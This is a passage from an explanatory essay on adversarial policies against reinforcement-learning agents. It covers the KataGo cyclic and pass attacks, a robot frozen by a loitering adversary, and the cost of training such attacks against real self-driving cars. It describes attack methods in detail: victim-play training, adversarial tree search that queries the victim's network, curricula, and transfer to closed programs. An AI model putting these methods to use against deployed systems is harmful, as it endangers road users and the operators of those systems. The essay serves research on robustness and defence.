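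Oddly, the older method scored 86% in its original paper but under 60% here, and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* got only 51% from it. Part of the reason may be that Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five adversaries. If so, the newer method may produce a strong attack more reliably without producing stronger attacks than the best of the old ones. That would still save encounters, because the attacker would need fewer attempts.

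The IMAP adversary also won differently, by learning to get up and intercept the runner as an ordinary blocker would. Some of its wins may therefore reflect skill at blocking rather than a peculiar weakness in the victim. Testing it against a masked runner would be a good way to find out how many.

Zheng and colleagues report that IMAP sometimes needed only a tenth as many samples as an earlier method. That result comes from an observation attack on a simulated walking robot, in which the attacker added small disturbances directly to the robot's inputs. It is therefore weak evidence of how many encounters an adversarial policy needs. IMAP's attacker also sees the full state of the game, including the victim's part, which is more than a driver in the next lane can see.

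### Freezing a helper robot by loitering

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) uses a much simpler setting than the humanoids' physical contests, where the complexity of the machines might explain why the attacks worked. A robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks around on the other side of a road. Neither can cross the road, so the human can't block or touch the robot. The robot receives the exact positions of everything, so it can't misperceive anything either.

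The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, for a maximum of 6, and loses 0.005 points per timestep. Lim and Soh trained five robots for 800,000 timesteps each, alongside a human who moved at random. All five learned to score close to the maximum. Lim and Soh then trained three adversarial humans for each robot, also for 800,000 timesteps, whose reward was the negative of the robot's.

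The adversaries learned to loiter. In a typical failure, the human lingered near a corner of the map, and the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until the episode ended. The most damaging adversary reduced a robot's average score by 126%, to below zero.

An adversary therefore doesn't need to control many of the victim's observations. The human in this experiment influenced the robot mainly through two numbers, the coordinates of its position, which were irrelevant to the robot's task. Lim and Soh examined the network and found that it had never learned to ignore these coordinates.

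The likely reason is that the human in training hadn't moved around enough. It picked a new random direction at every timestep and mostly stayed near its starting point, so the robot had rarely seen a human near the edge of the map. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human who walked in one direction for 5 to 15 timesteps before turning, and so covered much more ground. The adversaries had no visible effect on these robots. This defense takes less work than retraining against one adversary after another, but Lim and Soh caution that covering the possible observations so thoroughly may be infeasible in a more complex world.

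Some adversaries also worked against robots they had not been trained against. One robot's average score fell by 6.05 points when it was paired with an adversary trained against another robot, and a few such adversaries did more harm than those trained against the robot under attack. However, all five robots had the same design and training program and differed only in their random starting points.

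Episodes lasted at most 500 timesteps, so each adversary needed at least 1,600 encounters. This is far fewer than the 40,000 in You Shall Not Pass, as expected when the adversary only has to choose where to stand.

### Can an attacker manage with fewer encounters?

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests several ways to save encounters, although most of it wasn't designed for attacks on robots or cars.

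One way to reduce the number of training episodes an attack needs is to give the adversary more informative feedback. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied adversaries that take no part in the victim's task, see only what is nearby and don't know the victim's reward. They trained a network to estimate how much damage or delay the victim was suffering at each step, and used this estimate as the adversary's reward. In a highway driving simulator, the victim's success rate fell by 90% with this reward and by 25% with a conventional one. On one map of the strategy game StarCraft II, the adversaries needed 2 million training episodes, compared with 18 million using the conventional reward. Even 2 million would be an enormous number of encounters with a real machine.

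*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* has a language model write the adversary's reward function. The model proposes four versions, the attacker trains briefly with each, and the model uses the results to improve the best one. After four rounds and further training focused on the victim's most critical moments, the attack's success rate rose from 51% to 85% in You Shall Not Pass, and from 33% to 60% in a simulated highway merge. The method doesn't obviously reduce the training the attacker needs, because the attacker has to complete 16 short training runs against the victim before the main training begins.

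An attacker can also learn a model of the encounter and practice inside it. *SEBA* (2025) does this for observation attacks on policies that act on images. It trains a "world model" on recorded interactions to predict what happens next, and uses the predictions in place of some real interactions. The same idea should suit adversarial policies, since predicting the next state well requires predicting the victim's reactions. However, the predictions would be least reliable in rare situations that the recordings barely cover, which is where an adversary is most likely to find a weakness.

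The most striking reduction comes from reconstructing the victim. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), twelve language models tried to recreate a hidden game-playing program after watching it play. Each model saw 20 matches in each of five rounds and could write up to five opponents per round to provoke informative behavior. As with action sampling, it couldn't put the program into a situation of its choice. The models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap in behavior between a simple starting program and the hidden one.

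GPT-5, the strongest model in that comparison, did only slightly better when it could design its own opponents than when it could only watch. Rahmani and colleagues then had language models write programs to beat the hidden ones. The reconstructed code was imperfect, but every model had a higher average win rate with it than without it. Win rates were higher still with the true source code.

A hundred matches is far fewer than 40,000, but the victims were much easier to copy than a neural network. They were fixed programs of at most a few hundred lines, with rules such as moving toward the nearest food, and the models received a complete record of the game's states and the victim's actions. The results also depended heavily on the model and its tools. With better tools and more reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 cut its remaining error almost in half, so better results than the published ones are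 probably possible.

An attacker can also do most of the learning before meeting the victim. Murgoci and colleagues trained a poker program against a wide range of flawed opponents and let it consult the record of earlier hands. It learned to recognize an opponent's habits and exploit them without further training. In Leduc Hold'em, a simplified game with six cards, it won an average of 1.16 big blinds per hand against twelve kinds of opponent it had never met (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets). Without the record of earlier hands, its average fell to 0.52. *MAGE* (2026) similarly trains language model agents to gather information in two episodes and exploit it in a third. It was tested on tic-tac-toe and a poker game with three cards.

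For the merging driver, this would mean practicing on many other driving policies first and then needing only a few encounters with the real target. But Murgoci and colleagues wrote most of their poker opponents by hand, as short tables of probabilities, which was possible because the opponents were simple. A driving policy is too complex to write that way, so the attacker would need working driving systems to practice on.

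## Why is this access easy to get in board games?

An attacker can download a free, working Go program to practice on. KataGo, the program that Wang and colleagues attacked, is open source, and its training website offers hundreds of its networks, from weak early versions to the newest.

### What comes with the download

Anyone who runs KataGo on their own computer has gray-box access to it. They can enter any position, read the network's output and repeat this as often as they like. Their copy also stays frozen, even if KataGo's developers release a better version.

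The game itself also makes attacks easy to practice. A short program can apply the rules of Go exactly, so a practice game is the same as a real one. An attack that works in practice games will also work in real ones against the same program with the same settings. Resetting the game only means clearing the board. Losing does no damage, which matters because an untrained adversary loses almost every game.

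Games can also run in parallel. The stronger of Wang and colleagues' two main adversaries trained on about 1.01 million games, which would take about 115 years if each game lasted an hour and only one ran at a time.

Anyone who downloads KataGo can also read its weights, so a real attacker could have more than gray-box access. Wang and colleagues chose to limit themselves to it and did not use the weights, although copying them into the adversary would have given it a strong start. They also expected that starting from random weights would lead the adversary to find weaknesses instead of just getting better at Go.

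People without a copy of KataGo can still practice against it through action sampling. Bots based on KataGo play on KGS, an online Go server, where a person can challenge the same bot many times and adjust their strategy while the bot doesn't change.

### How the attack works

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. In Wang and colleagues' method, which they call victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen victim instead. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because learning from the victim's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo.

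Since the victim is frozen, the adversary faces a one-player problem, as the humanoid adversaries did. But it also plans ahead, using Monte Carlo tree search, the method that KataGo itself uses to choose moves. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much a program searches. From a position x, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

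V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average of the network's value estimates for the positions explored after c, and π(c) is the probability that the network gives to c. S(x) and S(c) count the positions in the parts of the tree that start at x and c, and α is a constant. V(c) favors moves that have led to high value estimates so far. The rest of the formula favors high-probability moves that the search has barely explored.

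On the opponent's turns, ordinary search looks for the replies that are worst for the searching program. That makes sense against a strong opponent, but it hides the opponent's blunders. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins unless the victim defends at once. Ordinary search assumes the victim will defend, so it rates the trap as worthless. But if the victim's network gives the defending move a probability of only 2%, and the victim samples its move directly from the network's probabilities, the trap wins 98% of the time.

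Wang and colleagues fixed this with a variant, adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS). In the "sample" version, A-MCTS-S, the search runs the victim's own network on each position where it is the victim's turn, then picks a move at random according to the probabilities the network outputs. In the example, 98% of the moves picked would fail to defend, so the search would rate the trap highly.

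This requires querying the victim's network, which is more access than sampling its actions. Most positions in the tree never occur in the game, so the attacker could not learn the victim's replies to them by playing. The adversary used 600 visits per move, so a single move can take hundreds of queries. If an average game had 100 adversary moves with 300 queries each, the 1.01 million training games would take about 30 billion queries.

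A-MCTS-S treats the victim as if it played without search, so a victim that does search will avoid some of the traps. The recursive version, A-MCTS-R, therefore runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. This predicts the victim much better, but it multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 would need about 2.5 million visits for each move.

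Wang and colleagues trained with A-MCTS-S, which takes less compute, and used A-MCTS-R to measure the benefit of predicting the victim's moves more accurately. They tested one adversary that had trained only against victims that did not search. Against a victim with 8 visits per move, it won 15% of games with A-MCTS-S and 88% with A-MCTS-R.

They also sketch a version of the attack that needs no queries. The attacker would train a separate network to predict the victim's moves from its past games, and the search would use those predictions. They did not try this, and they expected it to take a very large number of games. Other researchers had needed tens of millions of timesteps to imitate simulated robots this way, and Go is more complex. Action sampling might therefore be enough in principle, but it would require many more encounters.

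Wang and colleagues began with easier victims because an adversary with random weights would learn slowly if it lost every game to KataGo's best network. Their stronger adversary first played a small network from early in KataGo's training, and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half of its games. The eleventh network was KataGo's strongest, playing without search. After that, the victim searched more at each stage, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072.

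This curriculum was possible because KataGo's developers had published its whole training history. An attacker with only the latest version could still have adjusted the amount of search, but would have had no weak networks to train against first.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. It claimed one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won. The adversary then passed too, and the computer rules gave KataGo no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stones.

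This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

These rules were at least as common in KataGo's training as any other set, so it should have played well under them. Human players might still dismiss the attack as a technicality, because people agree which stones are dead after a game and remove them before counting. The attack was easy to stop. It no longer worked once KataGo used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also added a rule that KataGo could pass only when passing could not change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

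They repeated the attack against this defended victim and got a much more serious result. The new adversary drew KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

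Training this "cyclic" adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training computation, but used less than 2% as many games. The computation was high because the victim searched so much in the later stages of training.

The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the defended victim without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games when the victim used 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already better than any human at a little over 128 visits. The adversary also won 72% of games against the undefended version with 10 million visits, but they played only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

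More search makes KataGo harder to beat but doesn't solve the problem. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. When they gave it 1 billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS and ranked at about the level of a novice. Its wins against KataGo therefore come from a weakness in KataGo that ordinary opponents had not exposed, rather than from skill at Go.

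### What happens without the access?

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary against two other open-source programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary had never trained against either, and its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, so the predictions were often wrong. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, so the attack transferred, but very weakly.

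An expert Go player who co-wrote the paper did much better with the same idea. He studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that someone else ran, the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone, and he beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits per move.

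Other players then used cyclic attacks against more programs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) list Golaxy and FineArt among the vulnerable programs. Both are closed-source, so an outsider can't download them and query their networks. Wang and colleagues suggest an attacker could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one.

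The human and computer results are not a fair comparison, because the 14 wins were against a version of KataGo and the low percentages were against other programs. Still, there are good reasons to expect the idea to transfer better than the trained program.

The weakness is common. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's main developer, lightvector, recalled testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably a third program when the weakness was first noticed in 2020 or 2021, and finding it in all of them. Knowing about the weakness was apparently not enough to exploit it, since Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so before their attack.

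The trained adversary was also closely fitted to one victim. The same thing happened between versions of KataGo. By the end of training, the adversary that tricked KataGo into passing won almost every game against the latest network but only about 22% against an older, weaker one.

A person who understands the attack works toward a goal instead. The expert would set up a small group, let the program surround it, surround the program's stones in turn, and make the capture certain before the program defended. If the program played an unexpected move, he could look for another way to complete the ring. He could also play the rest of the board well, which the novice-level adversary could not.

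Tseng and colleagues provide a better measure of how much access helps an attacker. They trained a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from the one KataGo used at the time. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this program. After they trained the adversary further with query access to the new program, the adversary won 78%.

| Victim | Adversary with no training against this victim | Adversary with training against this victim |
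|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer program | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo's May 2023 network | 0 of 50 games (32 visits) | 47% (4,096 visits) |
| Leela Zero | 6.1% (up to 40,000 visits) | No result |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% (80,000 visits) | No result |

The visits in the table are the victim's. In the top two rows, the victim searched far more when it faced the adversary that had trained against it. The extra search should have made the victim harder to beat, so the true effect of access is probably larger than the table shows. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would probably also lose much more often to an adversary that had trained against them.

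An attacker can also play without querying the victim during the game. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won 81% of games with search and 13% when it used only its own network. Training it still required queries, but an attacker could then play a network like this on a server without having a copy of the victim.

Access to a closed system depends on who the attacker is. Timbers and colleagues (2022) attacked a proprietary replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, with a method that also used the victim's policy in the adversary's search. Their adversary won 90% of games when the victim did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They had this access because they used the original AlphaZero's code and worked with people who had built it. Wang and colleagues could not play against the replica to measure its strength, so they estimated from indirect comparisons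 that it was somewhere between the level of the top 300 human players and slightly above the best.

A company can therefore test its own closed program in a way that outsiders cannot, if it is willing to pay for the computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) criticizes the KataGo attack and a similar search-based method for relying on tree search, which takes a lot of computation. It presents MADRID, which looks for situations where a program fails and does so without training an adversary.

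### What if the victim changes?

From December 2022, KataGo's developers addressed the weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. This was enough to defeat the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network at only 32 visits.

Wang and colleagues then downloaded the new network and trained the adversary against it for another 1,155 GPU-days. The adversary's win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings of stones, in a slightly different way.

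The same thing happened twice more. Against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that it won 27% at 65,536 visits. A different adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones and then could not legally take one back. KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues responded with another cyclic adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

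They also tried a more thorough defense, retraining both sides in turn for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, the victim usually beat every adversary it had already trained against. But the adversary from the last round won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took 26% as much computation as training the victim.

Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the final victim, starting from an early version of the original adversary. It never played the victims from the intermediate rounds, and its training used less than 5% of the computation used to train the final victim. It won 81% of games when the victim searched with 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defense had made attacks harder against a victim that searched a lot.

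In these experiments, defending against one fixed attack took little computation, but defending against an attacker who could study the defended program was much harder. One update may therefore be enough to stop a working attack if the attacker can't get the new version. Attackers who can download it need more training, but so far they have always found another attack. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims.

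Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the victim while an adversary is still learning to exploit it. This would break the assumption that the victim is frozen, but only for a program that runs on its developer's own servers, because nobody can update a copy on the attacker's computer without the attacker's consent.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network appears to be the newest version of KataGo with a published attack success rate, and the networks have changed a great deal since, so it is uncertain how robust the current ones are. In July 2026, KataGo released its first official version that supports transformer networks, and in August it added the first of them to its main training run. Its training website lists a transformer as the highest-rated network.

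The switch probably did not remove the weakness by itself, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer program also lost to cyclic attacks. But their program was weaker and had no special training against those attacks. KataGo's training had included cyclic positions for years before it changed networks, which may have made the new networks more robust.

KataGo's ratings don't show how well a network resists an adversary, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which has learned to exploit the others as an adversary would. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked also had the highest rating of its time.

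A human player's win over KataGo in July 2026 is some evidence of the program's strength under the match conditions, but little evidence of whether adversarial policies can still beat it. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won by two games to one, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, a Korean newspaper report. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, explains that he started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game, he protected his lead by keeping the position simple, rather than luring the program into a huge fight over a ring of stones.

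In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found they could copy the trick. This closely resembles what Wang and colleagues reported in 2023, and he may have been describing that work. The article gives no games or version numbers, so it doesn't show whether the trick works on a 2026 network.

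Anyone with enough computing power could train an adversary against the latest network, because the new networks are as easy to download as the old ones. They could start with the published code for the attack.

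## Why is it harder to get with robots and vehicles?

An attacker can download KataGo and play a million games against it at home. The driver of the merging car has to practice on a real self-driving car in traffic, with almost none of the conveniences of the Go attack.

### How long would the training take?

Gleave and colleagues trained each of their adversaries for 20 million timesteps, which took about eight hours in simulation. Suppose that an adversary for the merging car needed just as many, and that it made 20 decisions a second. The driving alone would take

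20,000,000 / 20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A patient attacker could manage that. But if a merge lasts ten seconds, or 200 timesteps, 20 million timesteps make 100,000 merges, and the attacker has to set up every one of them. This means dropping back, waiting for a space in the traffic, catching up with the self-driving car and returning to the same gap at the same speed. At two minutes each, the resets take

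100,000 × 120 = 12,000,000 seconds ≈ 138.9 days

The total is about 150 days of driving around the clock, and resets account for 92% of it. Halving the reset time would save more than two months, but making each merge half as long would add 139 days of resets, because the same 20 million timesteps would then take 200,000 merges.

In simulation, Gleave and colleagues ran eight copies of the game at once. Attackers could do something similar with a robotaxi fleet, because many of its cars run the same software. Ten drivers could follow ten cars and pool their data.

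| | One car at a time | Ten cars at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.6 days | 1.2 days |
| Resetting | 138.9 days | 13.9 days |
| Total for one adversary | 150.5 days | 15.0 days |
| Total for five adversaries | 752 days | 75 days |
| Merges for one adversary | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The row for five adversaries is there because Gleave and colleagues trained five for each victim and reported the best.

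Working in parallel takes fewer days but doesn't reduce the number of merges. One adversary would still take about 3,600 hours of driving, so ten people driving eight hours a day would need 45 days. If one merge in 10,000 ended in a collision, the attacker should expect ten collisions, however many people shared the driving.

The figure of 20 million timesteps comes from one set of experiments, and some victims are much easier to exploit. The loitering adversaries that froze Lim and Soh's box-carrying robot trained for only 800,000 timesteps. Under the same assumptions about merges and resets, that would be 4,000 encounters, which one driver could complete in six days. Training an adversary on the road therefore can't be ruled out, although loitering is a far simpler task than merging in traffic.

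### Can the attacker start the same situation again?

A simulator puts both agents back in their starting positions on command. *Practice Is Not Free* measures how much time and human help resetting takes with a small robot arm, which moves a cube into a tray and then back onto the table so that each task resets the other. In its first unattended session, the arm made 11 attempts in ten minutes and needed a person's help once. Failed attempts took up 56% of the time it spent running its policies. At this rate, 100,000 attempts would take about nine weeks and need a person's help roughly 9,000 times. One ten-minute session is a small sample, but few robot tasks are easier to reset than moving a cube back and forth.

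Small differences in the starting state also matter. The arm's policy for placing the cube worked on its first try when it ran alone, then failed five times out of five in the repeating loop. In the loop, each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped, but every demonstration in its training had begun from one fixed position. Returning the arm to that position between attempts, which took about five seconds, solved the problem. An attacker who didn't know this could easily have thought their attack caused the five failures.

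Skipping resets and letting each encounter run into the next may not save most of the 139 days. In *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without regular resets, the robot's success rate peaked right after each reset and then declined, partly because the robot got into states it could not recover from. Only the methods that forced a reset whenever this happened kept improving.

People who control the whole scene can repeat attempts much more easily. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent automatically resets a robot's workspace after each attempt. If every reset took five seconds, 100,000 of them would take less than six days. The agent can also start the robot at the hardest moment of a task, such as just before inserting a pin, to avoid spending time on the easy parts. An attacker with a robot in a private workshop would benefit from both abilities. On a highway, the attacker controls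 one car among dozens and can't return the others to their earlier positions.

### What do failed attempts cost?

An untrained adversary acts mostly at random. The simulated humanoids could fall over thousands of times without harm, but a car that steered and braked at random beside another car would soon hit something. People who train their own robots already have to guard against such accidents. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines an earlier training method in which a person continually corrects the robot, for example when it is about to hit an obstacle or get stuck. These corrections take a lot of labor.

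In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues looked for movements of one car that make a nearby self-driving car fail, which is almost exactly the merging driver's problem. They acknowledge that an attacker could in theory search on real roads, but call such trials "unsafe and impractical" compared with simulation, where they ran their own search. They did not test this judgment, though the arithmetic above supports it.

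They also point out that an attacker who cared only about success could ram the victim, so they required the attacker's car to avoid crashes, obey traffic signals, stay on the correct side of the road and keep a safe distance. In a simulator, a program can discard every attempt that breaks one of these rules, but on a real road the car has already broken the rule by the time the attempt can be discarded.

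Crashes with self-driving cars also attract official attention. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, Waymo informed NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. Three months earlier, NHTSA had opened an investigation after a single incident in which a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus. These investigations concern the company, not attacks on its cars. But an attacker who caused a series of crashes would have to expect investigators to check the victims' camera recordings and notice the same car in the next lane.

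The expense also affects research. Demontis and colleagues found that researchers had not tried most attacks on driving policies in actual cars, which they attribute to the likely cost. The studies also mostly left out sensor noise, delays, weather and road conditions. There is therefore very little evidence about how well such attacks work on real vehicles, and some of them may work.

### What can the attacker see?

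In Song and colleagues' threat model, the attacker uses a camera and lidar to measure only the victim's speed and its position relative to the attacker's own car. The attacker cannot see the victim's sensor data, its forecast of where the merging car will go, or how close it came to braking.

This hinders action sampling less than one might expect, because anyone who can measure a car's speed can tell whether it braked hard. But the attacker's record of the state leaves out things that influence the victim, which makes its actions harder to interpret. The self-driving car may have braked for a pedestrian whom the merging driver couldn't see, and the attacker's learning algorithm would then reward whatever the merging car had just done.

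Suppose the self-driving car brakes hard for unrelated reasons in 1% of encounters, and a promising but still weak approach raises this to 1.1%. About ten of every eleven rewards would be accidental. To distinguish this approach from a useless one by conventional statistical standards (95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the attacker would need about 163,000 encounters with each. In a simulator, the attacker could reduce the accidental braking by removing the pedestrians.

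An attacker in the next lane cannot query a car's model. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) point out in *Crash Course* that researchers often describe query-based attacks as undemanding because they don't need the model's parameters. But to carry one out against a car's image recognition model, the attacker would have to own that model.

### Would the car do what its network outputs?

Even an attacker who could query a car's neural network might learn little about how the car would behave. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three open-source driving programs in a simulated town. The attacker had white-box access to each program's vision model and placed a printed patch in the scene to make the car either stop or leave its lane. In two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, a controller converts the model's proposed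 path into steering commands, and a rule can override that path if it points too far from the GPS route.

The patches made all three cars stop. The steering attacks all failed at first, although the patches changed the models' outputs. On a straight road, for example, TCP's model output a left turn, but the car kept going straight. Wong and colleagues then bypassed the models of TCP and NEAT and fed in a constant left turn, and the cars still stayed in their lanes. The patch worked on TCP only after they switched off its GPS rule, and on NEAT it failed even then, probably because of the controller. They calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations.

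Someone who had only queried TCP's model would have seen it propose a left turn and concluded that the attack worked. The same problem had appeared earlier in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), which tested representative attacks that hide objects from a car's detector. None caused a collision or traffic violation once the whole driving system was running. Attacks designed with the whole system in mind did significantly better, so an attacker who knows about the extra layers can sometimes get around them.

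The merging driver avoids this problem because the behavior of a car on the road already includes the effects of its controller and safety rules. Those layers make some failures rarer, so the attacker needs more encounters to see one. But they may offer little protection against the failure the merging driver wants. Forcing a stop was the only attack that worked on every program Wong and colleagues tested, and engineers have good reason to be wary of any rule that prevents a car from braking.

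### Does the victim stay frozen?

The 150-day calculation assumes that the car's policy stays the same throughout. Gleave and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that developers validate safety-critical systems and then freeze them.

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo describes running each candidate release through a set of simulated scenarios and comparing the results with acceptance criteria. Testing is also slow enough to discourage constant change. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) describes a suite of 224 tests for two driver-assistance functions that takes 59 hours of simulation time. Five updates to those functions produced 11 new software combinations, and running the whole suite on all of them would take 27 days. A policy that learned continuously while driving would change before such testing was finished.

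But each version stays frozen only until the next release. Waymo wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that deciding whether its system is ready "is not a one-time event", partly because the company upgrades the software repeatedly.

A recall gives an idea of how long an attacker might have. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes a software release dated August 20, 2025 that made some cars stopped for a school bus drive on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers identified the cause in October. On October 30 the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by November 17.

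The faulty version was therefore in wide use for about two months. A lone attacker who started in mid-September and needed 150 days would have been less than halfway through when the software changed, but ten drivers working around the clock could have finished in time.

Operators can also respond without changing the policy. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from places and times with a high risk of such floods, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A month later, seven cars drove into freeway construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and installed new software on all its driverless cars between June 16 and June 29, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*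 (2026). An attacker who had spent months developing an attack on freeway merging would have had no robotaxis there to test it on after the restriction.

Privately owned cars change less uniformly. In spring 2026, S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reported the release of version 14.3 of Tesla's driver-assistance system. Teslascope's *Software Updates*, an unofficial page that tracks owners' cars, soon listed versions 14.3.1, 14.3.2 and 14.3.3. Other cars were still receiving packages with version 14.2.2.5 or, on older hardware, 12.6.4. Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026), from another unofficial tracker, shows that a software package released on August 17 still contained driving version 14.2.2.5. A car can therefore get new software without a new driving policy, and an old policy can stay in use for months after its successor appears.

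Gleave and colleagues are right that an attacker can expect to face a fixed policy at any given time. Their assumption of "unlimited" access to it is much less realistic, because the attacker may have a few weeks or many months with that policy and usually can't know which.

### Does a weakness survive an update?

An update might remove a weakness, or it might change the policy only enough to block one way of exploiting it. With KataGo, special training stopped the original adversary, but new adversaries could still find a weakness. No comparable series of experiments exists for cars on the road, so the best evidence comes from faults that appeared without an attacker.

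In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the school bus fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months after the fix.

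The fix may have reduced the incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for two months before the fix, while the period afterward may have lasted most of a year, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become much rarer. The later incidents may also have a different cause, which is one of the things NHTSA wants to establish. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

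Other weaknesses may have lasted much longer. Waymo's recall for construction zones covers systems dating from March 2022 to May 2026, and its recall for flooded roads covers nearly the same period and two generations of the system. Some releases in those four years may not have failed in the same way, but the dates suggest that neither problem began with a recent update. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that vulnerabilities in the code of open-source driving software usually persisted across versions for more than six months, though these ordinary programming errors are only loosely comparable to flaws in a learned policy.

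An update can also create a weakness. The feature behind the school bus fault was in Waymo's software before August 2025, but it didn't cause the fault until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. An attacker who had studied the July version would not have found the fault.

An update probably hurts an attacker more when the attack is specific to one version of the policy. A sequence of small movements tuned to that version's reactions could stop working after a minor change. A policy's general tendency, such as braking whenever a nearby car drifts toward the lane line, is more likely to survive the update, and an attacker who knew about it would have a head start on the next version.

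### Driving is not a zero-sum game

Even if the attacker overcomes all of this and the self-driving car brakes hard every time, the car may still be driving as well as possible.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player breaks even on average against any opponent, so a player who keeps losing must be doing something wrong. This reasoning fails for driving, which is why Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum contests. Drivers mostly want to arrive without a crash, so they accommodate each other. Someone who doesn't care about the usual consequences can exploit that accommodation.

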